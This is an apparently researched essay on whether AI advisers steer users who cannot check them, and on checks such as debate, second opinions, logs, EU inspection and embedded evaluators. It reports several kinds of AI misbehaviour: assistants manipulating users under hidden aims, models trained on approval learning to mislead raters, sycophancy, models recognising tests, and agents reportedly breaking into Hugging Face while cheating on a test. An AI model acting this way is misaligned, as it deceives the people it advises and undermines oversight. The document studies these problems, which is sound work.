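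One model may also advise millions of people. Officials in the same ministry often think alike, but they differ in temperament and moral outlook. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that these differences help officials correct one another. An administration that relied on one system throughout would lose some of this variety. A biased model could mislead the minister, as a biased official can, but also people outside the administration, such as the deputy who questions the minister and the journalist who reports on both.

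A user who doubts one AI assistant can now get a second opinion from another company's assistant within a minute. If the two disagree, he may be as helpless as the tsar was when his ministries sent him contradictory memoranda, although he can at least ask each assistant to respond to the other. If they agree, they may have learned the same mistake from similar texts. The second assistant also has only the information he gives it, so if he gives it the first one's summary, it can't discover what the summary left out.

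Researchers can give an AI assistant the same case ten thousand times, changing one detail each time, and so detect a bias that no single answer would reveal. A minister could not test an official this way, because the official would remember the earlier versions. The method is less reliable if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed such recognition in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original conversations, which came from several models. Large tests also require money and access that most users don't have, so the developer usually knows much more about the assistant's habits than the user does.

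AI could also help the dilettante against the official. Caputo argues that expert agencies have always been hard to oversee because courts and legislatures lacked the resources to understand them. An assistant could explain technical material to a judge or deputy, identify the assumptions behind a decision and search a large record at little cost. Officials will have the same technology, and American federal agencies have already reported more than 3,600 uses of it. But parliament has more to gain where it has the right to see the files and too few people to read them. In the typhoid case, a committee with hardly any staff could have asked an assistant to search the ministry's correspondence for every alternative anyone had considered. It would have found the letters about the pipe if the ministry had handed them over.

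## Experiments on whether AI advice steers people who cannot check it

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant his age, his savings and how much risk he will accept, and asks which of two pension funds to choose. He follows its advice and picks a fund he would not have chosen alone. This doesn't show that the assistant steered him, because it may just have better information about pensions, and people often gain by deferring to a better-informed adviser. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the harm comes from a difference between the adviser's preferences and those of the person advised.

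A test for steering therefore has to change only the adviser's aim and keep the facts and the user's aims the same. A researcher could recruit several hundred people who want a pension and divide them at random into two equal groups. Both groups would choose between the same funds with help from the same assistant. In the first group, the assistant would have instructions to serve the user, and in the second, it would have secret instructions to sell a particular fund. If more people in the second group bought that fund, neither the funds nor the buyers' wishes could explain the difference.

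The researcher also has to find out whether the buyers noticed the assistant's aim or could judge its advice. If they know it earns a commission and understand what that means, its influence is like an ordinary salesman's. The largest experiments on AI influence only compare people an AI tried to persuade with people nobody tried to persuade. That measures how strongly AI can move opinion, but it doesn't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of slanted ones.

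### How strongly AI can persuade

AI now changes people's opinions more than skilled people do in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

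Ordinary people recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models averaged about 13 points. Most of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and tried again, reaching 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

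The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at about the same length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

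Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). During the conversation, at least, they were dilettantes in Weber's sense. But the AI always argued for the statement, so these experiments tested only persuasion. They can't show what the same people would have concluded after talking to an AI that was only trying to inform them.

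The fourth experiment measured a small decision about how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, and 21.3 pence more after talking to an AI. Donors may have been glad to hear what their money could do, and the result doesn't suggest that anyone gave against their own interests.

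### The cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, suggested that persuasive AI works mainly by supplying information. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants, and gave the models eight strategies. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best and were 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling the model to persuade. Instructions to recast an issue in moral terms worked worse than the simple instruction.

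Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. It also cites experiments by Lin and colleagues with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, which again found that AI persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

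Across the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the AI's claims were accurate, but the most persuasive instructions, which were to provide information, made some models less accurate. Under those instructions, 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI built to be as persuasive as possible would get about 30 per cent of its claims wrong, compared with 16 per cent for the average AI they tested.

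The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly may get more of them wrong. The user is then worse informed even though nobody meant to deceive him. This is closer to Weber's dilettante problem than to his account of secrecy.

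### Changing what the adviser wants

Two smaller studies come much closer to the steering test. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, to a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant. All three assistants ran on GPT-3.5 and differed only in instructions hidden from participants, much like those the public later discovered in Grok.

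In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and then used the assistant to learn more. Most used it as a search engine. About four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent asked for its opinion. Even so, Democrats who had talked to the conservative assistant became more favourable to conservative policies than Democrats who had talked to the neutral one. Republicans who had talked to the liberal assistant became less favourable to those policies.

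In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They showed the assistant a first budget, discussed it and then made a final one. After talking to the conservative assistant, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who had the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5. These results show steering even though a city budget has no correct answer, because people with the same politics and the same task chose differently depending on the instructions the assistant had been given.

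The assistants used much the same persuasive techniques whatever their bias, but they emphasised different sides of the question. The conservative one wrote about citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one wrote about a fairer society. The councillors in the experiments on officials responded to similar changes of emphasis.

A neutral assistant turned out to be hard to build. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral assistant moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal assistant moved them no further. Fisher and colleagues could still compare the assistants with each other, but not with a fully impartial one. They measured opinions only immediately afterwards, and they used a model that is now several generations old.

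The choices in the other study did have a best answer, at least in the researchers' judgement. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants invented situations with four options each. Some situations concerned purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a fixed budget. One tracker met the buyer's needs, another cost too much, a third looked cheap but required a subscription, and the last was probably a scam. Other situations were emotional, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

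Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One group's assistant had instructions to help the user. Another group's assistant earned 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third group's assistant had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

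In the purchasing decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases with the manipulative assistant and in 28 per cent with the helpful one. (The abstract gives 62 and 36 per cent, but the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report fits the lower pair.) In the emotional situations, the rates were 42 and 13 per cent. The hidden aim therefore raised the rate by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. The list of techniques made hardly any difference to how often people switched, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to steer its customers.

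About 87 per cent of the participants with the manipulative assistant still found it helpful. In the purchases, 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, and 29 per cent did so when the assistant had the list of techniques. More would probably have mentioned them if asked. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

### Training on approval

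An assistant could also learn to mislead people without anyone giving it a hidden aim. Developers commonly train models on human approval. People rate or compare answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the program scores highly. If the raters can't tell correct answers from ones that only look correct, the assistant may learn to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

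Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and tested whether people could judge their answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. The training barely improved the answers, but people approved of them more often after it. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent after it. The trained models cited invented or selective evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

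This study's evidence about people who cannot check an adviser has not held up well. It looked strong because the evaluators were in the position of the minister with ten minutes for the typhoid file, while the researchers knew the right answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only whether this study demonstrated it.

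*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general concern less directly. It compared a model before and after training of this kind. After training, more than 80 per cent of the model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, far more than before. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These results cover only the model's language and ratings, so they don't show that the answers led anyone to make a worse decision.

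### What happens in real conversations

Experiments tell participants what to discuss, so they can't show how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations.

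The researchers counted a person as disempowered if his beliefs were false, his value judgements were not really his own or his actions went against his values. By this definition, deferring to an assistant does no harm in itself. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300 by Anthropic's count. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer.

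In some conversations the harm seemed to have occurred. A user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some people regretted sending a message Claude had written for them because it didn't sound like them. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice have no particular reason to come back and say so. But the rates also depend on another model's reading of the transcripts. Its classifications were usually within one step of human raters' judgements, which is a weak test of accuracy on a scale with only four steps.

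Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was most common in conversations about personal matters. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. This doesn't fit well with the idea that technical ignorance creates the danger. People who ask about software may know more about the subject, or it may be easier to see that a program doesn't work than that a judgment about a friend is wrong.

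The assistant also seldom resembled an official with plans of his own. Distortions of reality most often came from the assistant agreeing too readily with the user, as a flattering courtier would, and users typically asked for the agreement and built on it. Sharma and colleagues did not vary the assistant's aims, so their study cannot show steering in the strict sense. But users gave these conversations more approval than average, so a developer who trained an assistant only to win such approval might get more flattery, even if he wanted less.

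Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started sending feedback.

### Do the least expert users move most?

Weber's argument implies that steering should work best on people who know least about the subject. A proper test would vary the adviser's aim and compare users who can judge the advice with users who can't, but none of these studies did both.

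| Study | Did the adviser's aim change? | Could people judge the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No, it always tried to persuade | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No, it always tried to persuade | They rarely noticed false claims |
| Fisher and colleagues | Yes | Poorly, because the opinion topics were unfamiliar |
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes | Largely, because they could read about every option |
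| Wen and colleagues | No, only its training changed | They had the material but little time |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Unknown, and it probably varied |

The experiment with obscure political topics comes nearest to testing people who cannot check the advice. Fisher and colleagues found the same results when they looked only at participants who had known nothing about a topic beforehand. This shows that an assistant can steer people who are forming an opinion for the first time. It doesn't show whether knowledge protects people, because hardly anyone is an expert on topics such as covenant marriage.

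In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This fits Weber's prediction only loosely, because the figures compare the AI with human persuaders and don't measure how far it moved people in total. People who know little also have more to learn, so even an honest conversation might reasonably change their minds more.

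Knowing about AI may make people slightly harder to steer. In the study of biased assistants, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on one set of topics. The other results that pointed the same way could have been due to chance. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and those who claimed to know a lot may have differed in other ways, such as being more confident in their opinions. In the study of hidden aims, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful purchasing choices, which suggests that confidence could matter as much as information.

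Noticing a bias did not seem to protect people from it. Slightly more than half of the participants with a biased assistant correctly said afterwards that it was biased, and it had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the rest. One explanation is that a mayor who realises his assistant favours the police still doesn't know how much the police need. But the groups were small, and the people who noticed may have had the most blatantly biased conversations. If those conversations were also the most persuasive, noticing could have helped without the results showing it.

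There is also little evidence that labels help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. Such a label identifies the author but not the author's aims. A user would learn much more from a notice that the assistant earns a commission on the second pension fund, but none of these experiments tested such a warning.

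### Advice that people reject or forget

People don't simply believe whatever an AI tells them. Among participants in the 2026 experiments who had opposed a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI for a quarter of an hour. That is far more than any group of human persuaders achieved, but about half of the opponents still did not support the statement.

Resisting advice is less desirable when the advice is good. In the study of hidden aims, participants who had the helpful assistant switched to the best purchase in 32 per cent of cases but to a harmful one in 28 per cent. Some may have ignored good advice, while others may have received poor advice, since the researchers acknowledge that even the helpful assistant may have been biased. The researchers would have had to compare each choice with the assistant's recommendation to separate these explanations.

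The same study found that people kept the best option more often in emotional situations (30 per cent of the time) than in purchases (13 per cent). Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust their own intuition in personal matters and are reluctant to take a machine's advice. But participants could keep the best option only if they had preferred it to begin with, and more of them may have recognised the best way to handle a quarrel than the best fitness tracker.

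Most of the effect on opinions also disappears with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. When 2,782 participants in the later study rated the same statements again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

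This is reassuring about a single conversation that changes someone's opinion of a policy, but less so about decisions people make on the spot. Someone who joins the wrong pension fund is still in it after forgetting the argument for it. The follow-up also provides little evidence about regular use, because its participants had held a few conversations at most. An official sees his minister every week, and many people now consult an assistant more often than that. None of these studies measured whether repeated advice in the same direction has a cumulative effect.

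## Ways to check an AI adviser that knows more than its user

Most people in those experiments had a single assistant and nothing to check it against. Weber described how a king could make his experts answer one another in council, and he wanted parliament to have access to files, sworn witnesses and a right of inquiry. These checks have counterparts for AI. A user who lacks technical knowledge can get help from a second model that criticizes the first one's reasoning. Records of what an assistant read and did can supply the official information that its summary leaves out. Hidden instructions and unpublished test results are more like official secrets, and a user usually needs someone with power over the developer to obtain them.

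### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest between two AI systems in front of a person who knows less than either of them:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
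5. One system wins and the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In their example, the judge asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that his passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports himself and only has to settle the last point in dispute.

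The same method can settle questions that are far too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose two systems disagree about how many prime numbers there are below a billion. One system gives a total for the whole range and a count for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first system then divides that half in the same way. After about thirty steps, the systems disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

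Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could decide any problem in the class PSPACE. A judge who sees only one system's answer and its supporting evidence can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. They offered this as an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms and no real system plays perfectly.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues said only experiments could settle. In their small experiment, a simple program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing systems chose the pixels. Neither system could show a pixel that wasn't in the image. Debate needs some evidence that the competing systems can't fake, so it couldn't settle how a coin landed if the coin stayed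 hidden.

Likewise, two officials arguing about whether the neighbouring town had refused to sell water could not settle the question unless one of them produced the letter. So debate can make up for a judge's lack of technical knowledge, but it can give him official information only if the debaters have the files and can show them to him.

### Does debate help the judge?

The earliest experiments with people gave mixed results. In 2022, researchers found that debates of one or two turns about a story did not make judges significantly more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that debate did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they attribute the difference to their format, in which debates lasted as long as the judge wanted, the judge could question the debaters,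 and the judge could not read the story at all.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that the models could read and quote but the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. Weaker models acting as judges answered 76 per cent correctly after a debate and 48 per cent without one.

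These debaters had something like official information, and their quotations let the judge check part of it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) added subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the debaters' advantage was greater ability. When the judges, which were weaker models, could see the same material as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

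*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, whose participants were closer to Weber's dilettante. The researchers tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew much about. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. One group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Another group, in an arrangement researchers call "consultancy", questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

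Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41 to 58 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it, from 51 to 49 per cent. The result is encouraging but modest, because random guessing would have been right half the time and the people who read debates had started lower, so they had more room to improve.

Combining several people's judgements helped further. When the researchers grouped the judges and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When they gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges, it rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

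Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like other models to do the judging, but the results were poor. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Most of the other models showed no significant change when the researchers had not assigned them a belief. Gemma's result suggests that a cheap model may not be able to judge debates between two expensive ones.

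In another design, the two models work through their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average when the judge was the weakest model tested, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. Weak judges could apparently follow an agreed chain of steps more easily than they could decide between two sophisticated arguments. But cooperating models may also agree on something false, and a weak judge would have trouble noticing.

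Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters by rewarding them for persuading a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the persuasion experiments, people rarely noticed false claims. In a debate, an opponent may point these out if it knows they are false.

### Second opinions and shared mistakes

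Two copies of the same model are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and two different assistants may share some gaps too. Suppose a tenant asks two assistants whether his lease allows the landlord to raise the rent, and each is right on 90 per cent of such yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 questions in 100 and both wrong on 1. They will therefore agree on 82, and only one of those answers, or 1.2 per cent, will be wrong.

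Now suppose the second assistant is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, but is wrong on 60 per cent of the questions that the first gets wrong. The table shows what happens over 1,000 questions.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Agreement still helps, because an agreed answer has a 6.5 per cent risk of being wrong, compared with 10 per cent for one assistant's answer. But a tenant who assumes the assistants' errors are independent will think the risk of an agreed answer is less than a fifth of what it is. He also gets fewer warnings. Of the 100 questions the first assistant gets wrong, the second contradicts it on 90 if their errors are independent, but on only 40 if they are shared. When the assistants disagree, each is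 equally likely to be right, so he knows to look further but not which one to believe.

The 60 per cent is an assumption. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer, so this measure can't replace the assumed figure. But they also found that errors were substantially more alike among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a basic design. The assistants a user would most like to consult may therefore be the least independent of one another.

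Some of this similarity may come from the questions. If one wrong option is nearly right, good models will tend to choose it even if they have little else in common. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. An assistant asked to mark another's answer may therefore approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

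Experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that AI models check one another better when they are not all the same model. They had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, after giving some of the judges false beliefs about its subject. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent on panels drawn from several different models. On panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, though this could have been chance. The copies tended to switch to the majority's answer, and those that were right switched more often than those that were wrong. A user who wants a second opinion may therefore do better to ask an assistant from another developer, and to get its answer before showing it the first one.

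### Records the user can open

If both assistants lack the same fact, the user may need to inspect the equivalent of an official's file. Some developers have published part of it. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for Claude in its own apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after another unauthorised change to them. Anyone can now check whether Grok's published instructions tell it to ignore criticism of xAI's owner. But published instructions don't cover products that other companies build on the same models, and reading them can't reveal a bias the model acquired in training.

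Links to sources are more useful for judging a single answer. If an assistant tells the tenant that a statute limits rent increases and links to it, he can open the page and see whether it does. He may be able to confirm an answer he could never have worked out himself. But the links don't show him what the assistant read and left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people acted as consultants in earlier experiments, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A list of everything the assistant opened would therefore be a better check than the sources it cited.

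For longer tasks, a user can ask for a log. For the billing program, it would show which of the two hundred files the assistant opened, which repairs failed and which tests it ran at the end. The user could compare the log with the assistant's one-paragraph report. The software that runs the assistant should write the log, because an assistant that gives a false account of its work could repeat it in a log it wrote itself.

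Logs can also be too long for a person to read. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from another organisation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered these agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. An ordinary user with ten minutes to check a long log would have to rely on the same kind of help.

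### The European Commission's right of inquiry

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can now demand a developer's internal files, which users can't do. The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which include the ones behind most assistants. Since August 2025 it has required developers to document new models, tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess the models' risks and report serious incidents.

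The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in the last week of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material.

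The AI Office's August requests for information were probably legally binding despite their title, which Mätzler gives as "Simple request for information" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Mondaq, such requests are binding, but companies need not answer "simple" ones about certain AI systems. The August requests concerned models, which come under a different article. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information also risks a fine.

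If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model. This makes it stronger in one respect than the members of the Bundestag, because Germany's constitutional court would not examine whether the government's answers to them were true. The Commission is building secure facilities for these tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has set up a channel for whistleblowers. Weber would have recognised this use of files, inspection and witnesses. He might also have pointed out that the Commission is itself an administration, so whatever it learns becomes its own official information.

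Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. A request does not show that a company has broken the law, so the Commission may have good reasons not to name them yet. But users can't find out from the Commission whether their assistant's developer is under scrutiny.

### Evaluators inside the companies

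On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the three people who proposed debate, made the promise for Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that evaluators would be able to watch models in training and speak directly to staff, but acknowledged that no standards yet existed for their access, reporting or funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business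 with a developer should do this job. Accenture's staff may be scrupulous, but the firm could lose business if it annoys Anthropic.

METR has fewer such ties. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results.

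How freely evaluators can publish remains in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

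In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had begun the work before the September promise and examined about eleven weeks of internal data. Anthropic removed details from the report about what was causing the speedup, because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't assess them without seeing what it removed.

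OpenAI signed safety agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that assessors will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, whose task is closest to a user's worries, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

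The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons and chooses which employees it may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but others agree. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and is glad the work is happening at all, but agrees that they do not have the access an employee has.

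The assessors owe their appointment partly to the organisation under investigation, as did the retired judge who read the American search terms for the Bundestag. They also lack the Commission's power to fine a company that refuses to cooperate.

### One user and one answer

Even a perfect inspection of a developer wouldn't show a user whether the assistant's advice is right for him. Suppose an evaluator with full access finds that an assistant gives sound pension advice in 95 of 100 tests. A man choosing a fund still doesn't know whether his question is like one of the other five, and his circumstances may differ from anything in the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much outside the specific settings tested.

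Inspection can still help the user indirectly. If an evaluator discovers that the assistant favours its developer's products, the user can allow for this, as Crawford and Sobel's minister allowed for his official's bias. The risk of discovery may also deter a developer from instructing the assistant to favour its products. But the user still would not know whether an unbiased assistant had misread the fees on his fund.

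*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in what researchers call consultancy, which did not help the participants in Carro and colleagues' study. The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because the consultant in that study argued for the false statement half the time, whereas a good assistant is right much more often.

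Debate doesn't necessarily fill the gap either. Irving and colleagues meant it mainly as a way to train models, and a trained system could then answer without showing the user a debate. The user could ask two assistants to argue in front of him, which may be worth half an hour for a decision about a pension but hardly for one about a podcast. He would then have to decide when to trust his own verdict. When people judged debates for Carro and colleagues, they were at least 85 per cent confident afterwards in only about 28 per cent of their judgements, and three quarters of those judgements were right.
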